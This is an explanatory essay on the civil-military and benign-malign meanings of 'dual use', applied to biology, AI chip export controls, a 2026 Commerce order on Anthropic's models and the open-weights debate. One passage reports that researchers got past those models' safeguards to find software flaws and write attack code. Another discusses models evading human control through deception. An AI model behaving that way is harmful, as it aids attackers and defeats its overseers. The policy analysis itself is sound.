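# The two meanings of "dual use" applied to AI: civil versus military, benign versus malign

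## The two meanings of "dual use" and how they cross

"Dual use" is a security policy term with two meanings. In arms control and export control, it has a civil–military sense, describing things with both civilian and military applications, such as jet engines, computers and industrial solvents. In the life sciences, since 2001, it has mostly had a benign–malign sense, describing research that people can use for good or harm, whoever they are.

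Both senses appear in policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments restrict exports of AI chips partly because foreign armies could use them. Developers forbid customers to use their models to plan crimes. In 2023 the US government named a class of AI system the "dual-use foundation model". Whether a rule written for one sense also works for the other depends on how the two senses relate. People writing about weapons and biology were studying that relationship well before the discussion included AI.

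### The older sense and the newer one

The civil–military sense comes from the Cold War. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal group of Western governments that began coordinating their restrictions on trade with the Communist countries on 1 January 1950. It kept three lists: munitions, atomic energy, and industrial and commercial goods. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, described the industrial list in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The list contained "dual-use items", nominally civilian goods with military potential, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members seldom argued over munitions or nuclear materials, so most of CoCom's work concerned this list. When a firm asked for an exception, US officials considered the item's technical specifications, its end user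 and end use (who would finally receive it and what they would do with it), and whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. Because the Soviet armed forces were the adversary, officials did not have to judge whether they would use a computer for good or evil.

OTA was using the term in 1979, fourteen years before the earliest use that *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* reports, in a 1993 OTA report. The 1979 text doesn't present the term as new, so it may well be older. In 1982 the National Academies also named "dual-use items" as one of CoCom's three lists.

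OTA's 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction described dual-use technologies and products as "those also having legitimate applications". The word "legitimate" implies a moral or legal judgement that "civilian" would not. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* treats the wording as equating "legitimate" with "non-military". That goes slightly too far, because OTA's sentence leaves open whether military applications other than weapons of mass destruction, such as ordinary artillery shells, count as legitimate. Still, a judgement about good and bad uses had entered the older, civil-versus-military sense of "dual use" some years before the newer, benign-versus-malign sense had a name.

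The newer sense took hold because of an accident in a laboratory. Australian scientists wanted an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically breed out of control in parts of the country. They spliced a single gene, interleukin-4, which helps to regulate immune reactions, into a mild mousepox virus. As Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, tell the story, the result was a strain that killed mice with natural resistance and vaccinated mice too. The *Journal of Virology* published the work in 2001. The worry was that the same gene might do the same for smallpox, against which vaccination is the only defence. The technique was in standard textbooks and needed no unusual equipment, though anyone who wanted to try it on smallpox would first need the virus, which officially exists in two secure facilities.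 (Accounts of the death rates differ. *Dual-use decision making* gives 100 per cent for vaccinated mice and 60 per cent for genetically resistant ones, but a group at St Louis University later had to modify the method to reach 100 per cent in vaccinated mice, which suggests that the Australian strain fell short of it.)

Later in 2001 someone posted letters laced with anthrax to US senators and media figures, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The letters were unrelated to the mousepox work, but they made biological attack a political issue. US civilian spending on biodefence rose from $417 million in 2001 to $7,650 million in 2004, according to *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research* (Rappert, 2007).

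In October 2003 the US National Research Council released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink Report after the committee's chair, the biologist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would show how to defeat a vaccine, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. Earlier policy had tried to stop the spread of materials and technologies, partly through export controls. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, the Fink Report shifted the concern to research itself. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) credits the report with introducing the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research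 that someone could misuse. Although the report did more than any other document to spread the benign–malign sense of "dual use", the committee defined the term in the older civil–military sense from arms control, as technologies intended for civilian application that also have military uses.

In a 2018 letter in the *Forum* of Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Moreno, a professor of ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, called the old civil-versus-military sense "less moral, and more strategic" than the new benign-versus-malign one. A virus that kills every victim has obvious malign uses, but its military uses are not obvious, because nobody can control it after release. An army would probably not want such a weapon, but an apocalyptic cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, might. Military uses can also be benign. Moreno gives the example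 of drugs for post-traumatic stress disorder, which do good whether or not the patient takes them in a theatre of war.

### Four combinations

Miller and Selgelid had already set this out more formally. They sort the purposes of research along two axes, good or harmful and military or non-military, and then divide military purposes into offensive and protective. The first two axes, they write, "do not necessarily mirror one another". Their own cases fill all four combinations:

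| | Good purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-military** | Engineering a virus to sterilise mice and end mouse plagues | A drug supplier releases a pathogen so that the sick will buy its drug |
| **Military** | Studying how a pathogen behaves as an aerosol, purely to prepare defences in a just war | Spraying that pathogen on people in an unjust war |

The bottom left cell contains military uses that are benign, and the top right cell contains civilian uses that are harmful. So we can't infer whether a use is harmful from whether it is military, or the reverse. Military uses may still do harm more often than civilian ones, but that claim needs separate evidence.

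Later usage in the life sciences fits the table. In *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, "misuse" covers any unethical or malicious application, whether civilian or military. Nicholas Evans likewise warns in a 2017 article for The Conversation that the division between military and civilian uses does not always match the division between good and bad ones. The packet switching that underlies the internet began as a way for military installations to communicate in a nuclear war, while police use of equipment and tactics meant for soldiers is civilian but disputed.

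Evans counts offence versus defence as a third meaning of "dual use", while Miller and Selgelid make it a subdivision of the military row. Evans's choice has some merit, because the Biological Weapons Convention depends on that distinction. The treaty allows work on dangerous agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" and draws no formal line between civilian and military laboratories. A civilian finding may therefore pass to an army, as Miller and Selgelid note, provided the army wants it for protection.

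Protective research can look exactly like offensive research. To defend people against a weapon, researchers must learn how the agent infects, how it evades the immune system and how an attacker might disperse it. An attacker needs the same knowledge. Between 1997 and 2000, in Project Clear Vision, American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents. The US government maintained that the aim was protection, but Evans places the work on the edge of what the convention permits.

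Miller and Selgelid also distinguish between the original users of research and secondary users, who take it up for some other purpose. The table classifies people's purposes, so one aerosol study can belong in the bottom left cell for the scientists who ran it and in the bottom right for whoever copies it.

The same exercise works outside biology. Here, purely as an illustration, is a single imagined image-recognition system in the hands of four users:

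| | Good purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-military** | A rescue service searches drone photographs for flood survivors | A stalker searches street photographs for a woman who moved away to escape him |
| **Military** | A navy searches camera images for drifting mines in a shipping lane | A militia searches checkpoint photographs for members of an ethnic group it means to kill |

The software is identical in all four cells. A rule that keeps it from military users stops both the militia and the minesweepers, but not the stalker. A rule against harmful uses targets only the militia and the stalker, but enforcing it requires finding out what each user is doing, which is usually harder than finding out whether the user is military.

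### Resnik's complaint and Forge's definition

None of this settles which items should be called "dual use". The ethicist David Resnik complained in 2009 that the discussion, including Miller and Selgelid's article, had no workable definition of the term. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, says Resnik wanted a definition narrow enough to keep control manageable and broad enough to cover what is really worrying. A definition limited to laboratory work on microbes would probably miss an article published in a scientific journal in 2005 on how terrorists could poison the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. Including everything with a conceivable bad use would be too broad, since even kitchen scissors would count.

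Forge's answer starts with three kinds of thing that can be dual use: research (including experiments and development), technology (the designs and know-how that research yields) and artefacts (physical products). In an example Forge takes from the British Medical Association, a technique for making a fine aerosol of bacteria to control gypsy moths will also make an aerosol of anthrax, because the two bacteria are so similar. The technique is dual-use technology, so the research behind it was dual-use research, whether or not anyone realised it. Among artefacts, ammonium nitrate is both a fertiliser and a bomb ingredient, and Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. Nails and mobile phones are also used in bombs, but Forge sees no point in calling them dual use because no government could control them.

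For Forge, a merely possible bad use does not make something dual use, because the category would then be too large to regulate. The label also depends on context. An artefact is dual use only if there is a threat, meaning that some group intends to make and use an improvised weapon. Threats come and go, so a pair of scissors becomes dual use at the airport security gate and stops being so at the exit from baggage claim. For research findings, the test is risk, meaning the likelihood that someone will use them to design weapons. The last contextual factor is values, because somebody has to decide which purposes are good and which are bad.

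Under the resulting definition, an item is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. In both cases, weapons must not be the item's primary or intended purpose. Forge gives no figure for "sufficiently high" and leaves open whether the definition meets Resnik's challenge.

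How the two senses relate depends mostly on the values assumed. Forge counts every instance of weapons innovation as a bad use, "even those done in the name of national defence by friendly states", and acknowledges assuming this without argument, but defends it in other work. On this assumption the two axes partly merge, because turning a civilian finding into a weapon is a bad use whichever army ordered it. They remain partly separate because military hospitals and gas masks are not weapons, and because some harmful uses do not involve weapons either. The imagined stalker does harm without a weapon, so on Forge's definition that use would not make the image-recognition system dual use.

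A just-war theorist, who holds that some wars and some weapons are permissible, would reject the assumption, as would most defence ministries. Moreno thinks that only "the most ardent pacifist" would refuse weapons altogether. Forge therefore links the two senses of "dual use" through a moral premise rather than deriving one from the other, and a reader who does not share that premise still has four separate cells.

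### Who defines the danger

In *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences*, Bezuidenhout and Rappert (2012) mention both senses early on, then turn to how the life sciences came to frame the problem. In the 2007 book chapter, Brian Rappert approaches dual-use research as a sociologist might approach road rage or homelessness, where public alarm can rise and fall while the facts stay much the same. Who gets to define the danger therefore matters in his approach.

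Scientists were mostly expected to police their own research. The Fink committee wanted to extend the life sciences' existing habits of self-governance, and it did not try to estimate the size of the danger or compare it with other threats. George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism and was among the sternest commentators of the time, also left most of the policing to researchers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government set up on the committee's advice, later proposed that each project's leader judge first whether the work was of concern, using a form that takes little time to fill in. A group at the University of Maryland objected that project leaders have an interest in their own research going ahead and seldom know much about security, and it proposed licences and independent review.

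Rappert also objects to judging research one experiment or one manuscript at a time, as reviewers have mostly done since the Fink Report. These reviews have found very little. Journals that introduced security reviews at first changed two manuscripts out of tens of thousands and rejected none. As of 2012, Bezuidenhout and Rappert knew of no paper or grant proposal that had been rejected on security grounds. In the best-known dispute, over research on a mutated H5N1 flu virus in ferrets, the advisory board asked for cuts in late 2011 and withdrew the request in March 2012.

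Rappert suspects that reviewers found little because they were looking at the wrong thing, and would rather ask "What is being made routine?" The artificial poliovirus of 2002 supports his view. Steven Block of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than "a stunt", because biologists had long known that it was possible. He may have been right, but in late 2003 a team that included Craig Venter assembled a different virus, one that infects bacteria, in fourteen days. A reviewer who judged each paper separately could have approved both and missed the trend. CoCom was less likely to make this mistake because it controlled whole classes of goods and revised its lists every few years.

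In 2015, Imperiale and Casadevall similarly concluded that the term had failed in practice to identify the research that needs extra scrutiny. Rappert, though, criticizes how reviewers use the term, and his criticism would not undermine the benign–malign sense if they applied that sense to whole lines of research.

### Replacing the term

Tara Mahfoud, Christine Aicardi, Saheli Datta and Nikolas Rose would rather drop the term. In *The Limits of Dual Use*, the 2018 article in Issues in Science and Technology that prompted Moreno's letter, they argue that civilian and military life are too mixed to separate, now that soldiers work in homeland security and university scientists take defence money. They want regulators to identify harmful or undesirable uses in four domains instead: political, security, intelligence and military. Their examples come from neuroscience. Brain stimulation might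 shift people's attitudes to a minority or a party, brain scans might help interrogators, and implants might let one soldier steer several distant robots. Their security example is calmatives, chemicals that incapacitate people by acting on the nervous system. An overdose of one such chemical, fentanyl, killed many of the hostages whom the authorities rescued in the Russian theatre siege of 2002.

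Moreno replied that they had blurred a distinction the field already had, and the text supports this criticism. They present "dual use" as a division between civilian and military, then describe export controls on dual-use goods as resting on moral ideas of good and bad use. Some of the vagueness they object to comes from using one term in both senses. Their four domains do not remove the moral question either. An anti-smoking campaign and the manipulation of an election are both political uses of brain research, and someone still has to judge which is acceptable. Miller and Selgelid's drug supplier, who acts for profit, fits none of the four. The scheme's strength is that it includes police and intelligence agencies, whose work a civil–military division handles badly. Moreno doubted that labels matter as much as strong institutions, since manipulation is still manipulation whether or not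 it involves neuroscience.

Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford, who has spent years working on chemical and biological disarmament, gave a more practical answer in the same issue as Moreno. He did not object to greater precision about political, security and intelligence uses. But he expected "dual use" to remain the best term for military matters, especially chemical and biological weapons, because it had been in use for so long that changing it would only confuse people.

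Keeping the term has also caused confusion. In 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) listed the several meanings of "dual-use" first among five challenges that new research funding poses for export controls. European governments have begun to pay for research that is "dual-use by design", in which scientists plan for both civilian and military applications from the start. Dual use is a reason to fund these projects, whereas it leads export licensing officers to examine a shipment more closely. Export controls do not automatically cover research that is dual-use by design.

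## Export controls on chips and models

An exporter checking whether a shipment needs a licence looks first at the item, then at the buyer. Governments publish lists that describe controlled items by technical specification, such as a computer's speed. Unlisted items can still need a licence because of their end use or end user, as SIPRI notes in its work on AI transfers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each entry on its list a classification number. For example, 4A004 covers certain computers, including "neural computers".

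Once the exporter has the number, it looks up the destination, since the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. It then checks the end user. *Don't Forget the Catch-All*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese chip firm that BIS has put on its Entity List of restricted organisations. Finally, the exporter checks the end use. "Catch-all" controls can require a licence even for an item that is not on any list if the exporter knows that it is going to, for example, a missile programme.

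Officials can change their policy for granting or refusing licences without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The legal definitions start from the civil–military sense. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 defines dual-use items as items with both civil and military uses, and expressly includes anything that could help to make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a dual-use item has both civilian applications and applications related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The American definition therefore extends beyond military use to use by terrorists and by police, who are civilians in most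 countries.

### Where export law already deals with harm

Some export control clauses are about harm, regardless of who causes it. Under the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction, an exporter who learns that an ordinary pump is going to a chemical weapons plant must contact the authorities before shipping it. This would apply whether the plant belonged to an army or to a cult like Aum Shinrikyo.

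The EU regulation has a similar clause for unlisted surveillance tools. Exporters need authorisation if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use the tools for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The likely buyer is a police force or a civilian intelligence agency, so a purely civil–military test would miss these sales. The United Kingdom puts goods such as electric-shock belts and gallows on a human rights list, separate from its military and dual-use lists, and hardly anyone would call a gallows "dual use" in either sense.

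So export law can act on the benign–malign sense when legislators name a particular harm. The US chip controls mix this sense with the civil–military one. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified them by the need to limit weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, while trying not to interfere unduly with commercial trade.

### The rule of November 2026

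Those controls had a large gap. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in another country. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

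BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which came into force on 19 November 2026, aims to close the gap by controlling the chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then.

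"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip launched in 2022, scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add up the computing power of data centres they run as a linked whole.

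The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The data-centre requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people, because "these functions do not pose the same national security threat".

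| Test | What decides it | Sense of "dual use" |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Where the customer or its ultimate parent is based | Civil–military, with nationality standing in for a link to a foreign army |
| Threshold | How much computing power the data centre provides | Neither |
| Five countries | The risk that chips will move on to a restricted buyer | Civil–military, one step further removed |
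| US exemption | The buyer's nationality, plus reports | Civil–military, again through nationality |
| Recommender exemption | What the computing is for | Some of each: officials judge a use by its threat to US security |

Only the recommender exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. It is also in tension with one of the dangers that BIS lists, "weaponized disinformation", because recommender systems determine which posts millions of people see. Most of the listed dangers, such as better weapons and cyber-espionage, have little to do with recommending products.

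Press coverage has further blurred the two senses of "dual use". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, attributes the rule to growing concern about AI in hacking and bioweapon design. BIS mentions cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but as military and intelligence activities that foreign companies' models might support. A reader who took the rule for a general protection against hackers would wrongly expect it to stop domestic hackers too.

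The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and no one ever enforced. The rule would have set worldwide licensing for chips and created a new classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting those weights would have required a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies based in about 18 allied countries. The threshold measured capability, and the exception, like the headquarters test of 2026, was based on nationality, so neither depended on whether the recipient meant to do harm.

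### Two customers

Suppose a drug company in Shanghai rents a thousand H100s in a Norwegian data centre to search for new antibiotics. The project is neither military nor harmful, but the chips need a licence. Renting through a Swiss subsidiary would not remove that requirement, because the ultimate parent is still in Shanghai. Officials would consider the application case by case and might well approve it, but the company would face delay and uncertainty. A shopping app from the same city could use the same thousand chips to recommend cosmetics without anyone needing a licence.

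Suppose an American rents a few chips in Virginia to write ransomware. No chip leaves the country and the customer has no Chinese parent, so the rule does not apply. It also would not apply if the American rented them in Norway. Criminal law forbids the attack, and the cloud provider's terms probably do too.

In the two-by-two table, the rule burdens a good civilian use and ignores a harmful one. That is defensible if the rule is aimed at foreign armies, since governments can accept the delay to the antibiotics and leave ransomware to the police. The rule would fail in both cases if its purpose were to prevent misuse.

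### Telling civilian from military use

BIS relies on headquarters largely because it cannot see what customers do. Writing about arms control in 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. It is high for a missile silo but low for general-purpose chips, which do the same arithmetic whether the customer is modelling a protein or a warhead. An inspector could count the servers and measure the electricity they draw without learning which. The data centre's operator also knows the customer's name and how much computing it buys, but often not the code or the data, which customers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep private.

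Supporters of the controls argue that if outsiders can't tell civilian from military use, the army could use a civilian firm's computing power. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS argued that China wants advanced chips and AI models to surpass the United States militarily. There is some evidence that Chinese military researchers use civilian AI. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. But Llama was free to download, so the case is weaker evidence about rented chips.

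China's government is the most vocal critic of the controls. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and interfering with normal trade. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports the same complaint from China's Commerce Ministry.

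Some American descriptions of the policy support China's charge, though China is not a neutral judge. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on compliance, describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' AI computing for both military and civilian purposes. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the new rule as a way to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protect America's lead in AI. Keeping chips from people with bad intentions fits the benign–malign sense of "dual use", but protecting a national lead fits neither sense and could justify restraining a company that has no military customers and does no harm.

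The risk of diversion is a good reason to cover civilian firms, but a poor reason to treat chips used to develop antibiotics more strictly than chips used to run a shopping app for cosmetics, because an army could divert either just as easily. The rule requires a new licence if the use changes, but someone has to notice the change, which is hard when civilian and military uses look alike.

### The order on Anthropic's models

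In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against what looked like a misuse problem. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards that let them use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. Anyone who learned the method could use it, regardless of nationality.

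Commerce nevertheless relied partly on a clause about military-intelligence end uses and end users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the order covered every foreign person everywhere, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the firm knows of no precedent for that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

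Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models about three weeks after imposing them.

Mixing the two senses of "dual use" caused an identifiable error here. An order meant to stop attackers from using a hacking tool should not depend on their nationality, but on paper this one barred a Canadian office worker and let an American criminal keep using the tool. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, adds that an American could have queried the model and forwarded the answers abroad. In the order's defence, Commerce used the powers it had against what it saw as an urgent threat, and the shutdown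 did keep the models from criminals of every nationality, but only because Anthropic had difficulty telling its users apart.

Using a model also probably does not count as an export. The Harvard essay notes that users never see the weights or the source code, and that BIS has said "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay counters that giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

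### Controlled information in model outputs

A model's answers raise a separate problem because users receive them. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, gives the example of someone in a restricted country asking an American model for missile guidance code or the design of a radar component. Today's leading models can probably produce information that US law controls, either as defence technical data or as dual-use technology, and keeping the weights secret would not prevent this.

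Export law developed around discrete transfers, in which an engineer sends a known file to a known recipient and can check both beforehand. A chatbot generates its answers on request, so its developer can't check each one in advance. The Harvard essay discusses a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This approach would avoid the dispute over whether access to a model is an export, but officials would have to judge answers one at a time, and the developer would need to know who was reading each one.

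US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. If missile guidance code is controlled technology, showing it to a French student in Boston could be an export, but showing it to an American who plans to fire a missile at a stadium would not be. A developer that wants to stop the American needs a rule about the request itself.

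### The biologists' objection

The National Academies' Fink committee had already decided against export controls as the way to manage risky life-science research. It argued that the techniques and materials were easy to obtain and the expertise was spread around the world, so restrictions in the United States alone would hold back American medicine and do little to stop misuse elsewhere.

That reasoning does not apply to advanced chips. Very few companies can make them, and a chip cannot be copied as a laboratory method can. The forecasts of renting and smuggling suggest that Chinese companies have trouble getting enough chips by other means. Unpublished weights are an intermediate case, since a company can guard them on its own servers but a thief needs only one copy. Model outputs are closest to the committee's case, because similar information may be available from a textbook or another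 country's model.

Even where an export control can keep something scarce, it restricts only people in other countries. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, whom export controls would not have stopped.

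## The debate over releasing model weights

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created the category "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a general AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The *Glossary* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gives the order's full definition. To qualify, a model needed broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of applications. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

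The order listed three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

Although "dual use" came from arms control, the definition does not mention military or civilian uses. Help for non-experts fits the benign–malign sense, since armies already have experts. Cyberattacks are also closer to that sense because the wording covers attacks by anyone, though armed forces carry out cyberattacks too.

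A model's evasion of human control fits neither sense of "dual use". Both senses assume a user with a purpose, but a model that deceives its operators could do harm even if everyone using it meant well. In 2024 NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative", partly because AI agents could not yet do complex or open-ended tasks, a reason that is now out of date. NTIA also noted that people who download a model can remove its safeguards and give it more permissions than its developer intended, so a well-meaning but careless user could add to the danger.

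A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. That makes sense for open-weight models, because a safeguard that works on a company's own servers may no longer work once someone downloads the weights.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. Current US policy uses the term "covered frontier model", which comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could guide a novice through making nerve gas.

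The 2026 order invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It does not authorise a compulsory licence for publishing a model, but Conner (2026) calls the resulting system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. As of mid-October, the government had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models were covered.

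### Two objections to open release

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI. The main drawback, according to the post, is that nobody can control access, so criminals can use the model too. Other critics worry more about foreign armies than about criminals. The two objections call for different evidence and different measures.

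| | A rival state's armed forces gain a capability | An individual anywhere gains a means of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Military units do something with the model that they could not do with their own country's models | Novices with the model get further towards a weapon or a cyberattack than novices with a search engine and older models |
| **Who must be stopped** | A few large organisations, mostly known to intelligence agencies | Anyone, including the developer's fellow citizens |
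| **Possible measures** | Restrict the chips needed to run the model on a large scale; keep the best weights private | Test before release and withhold dangerous models; strengthen defences, for example by fixing software flaws |

Evidence for one objection may be irrelevant to the other. An army might value a model that plans supply routes well even if it is no help with virology, but might have little use for one that helps a lone attacker make an uncontrollable virus.

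Advocates of controls often cite military and malicious uses together. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, the Biden administration privately argued for restricting AI exports because AI improves military equipment and intelligence gathering and helps non-state actors develop deepfakes and biological weapons. Officials seemed likely to base the restrictions on computing power. Among non-state actors, however, export restrictions could at most hinder those abroad.

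### Llama in two armies

The best-known evidence of military use concerns Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. The researchers had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, which was meant for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Meta replied that its terms forbade military use, but it had no way to recall the weights.

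Within days Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. Its terms had previously banned all military use, which is the simplest civil–military rule. Permission now depended on whose military it was. ChatBIT and an American intelligence tool built on Llama would both be military uses, so anyone who objects only to ChatBIT is objecting to the user rather than to military use. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on export controls, recognises both that AI can improve American warfighting and that adversaries can use American AI to build up their own military power.

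ChatBIT is weak evidence that China gained much from the release of Llama's weights. It shows that military researchers will use a foreign model if they can download it, but Reuters could not confirm how capable the tool was. Meta said a single outdated model was irrelevant given China's own investment in AI. Meta had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has become more plausible as Chinese models have improved. The case also provides no evidence about what an individual could do with Llama. At 13 billion parameters, the Llama model it used was arguably too small to count as a "dual-use foundation model".

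### The 2024 test of marginal risk

Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and NTIA published its report in July 2024. The report examined marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models or other existing technology. For example, if a model provides a recipe for poison that people can also find with a search engine, its marginal risk is small, even though the recipe is dangerous. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew.

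The test works for both objections, but the baseline for a foreign army is whatever its own country can build, while the baseline for an individual is what anyone can already find or download. So a new American model might add almost nothing to the Chinese army's abilities while giving a novice in Ohio something new, or the reverse.

Applying the test to one release at a time can miss a gradual increase in risk. If each new open model is only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last, every release passes because the previous one has raised the baseline, yet after ten releases the attacker may be far better equipped. Brian Rappert made a similar complaint about reviewing biology papers one at a time. A government could avoid the problem by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2024.

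The Trump administration went further than NTIA and treated open weights as a national asset. In August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said America needed to offer the best open models for others to build on. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that he opposed export controls on them.

### Why publication escapes export law

US export rules mostly do not apply to technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, so posting a model's weights online generally needs no licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have kept this exemption while controlling the most advanced closed weights. A company would have needed a licence to send closed weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, but not to publish equally capable weights online. A post on the forum LessWrong calls this *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

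The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Each advance in open models could therefore have freed more closed models from control. If a company privately improved an open-weight model, the result became a controlled item only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

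The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Tech Policy Press adds the practical reason that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication.

The exemption for published weights makes more sense when the concern is military rivalry, because publication also helps American firms, including those that supply the Pentagon, whereas a private transfer helps only the recipient. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines how rules for commercial AI might affect defence production, using open models as a test case. If the concern is misuse, however, the exemption is backwards, because it favours the kind of release that reaches the most possible attackers.

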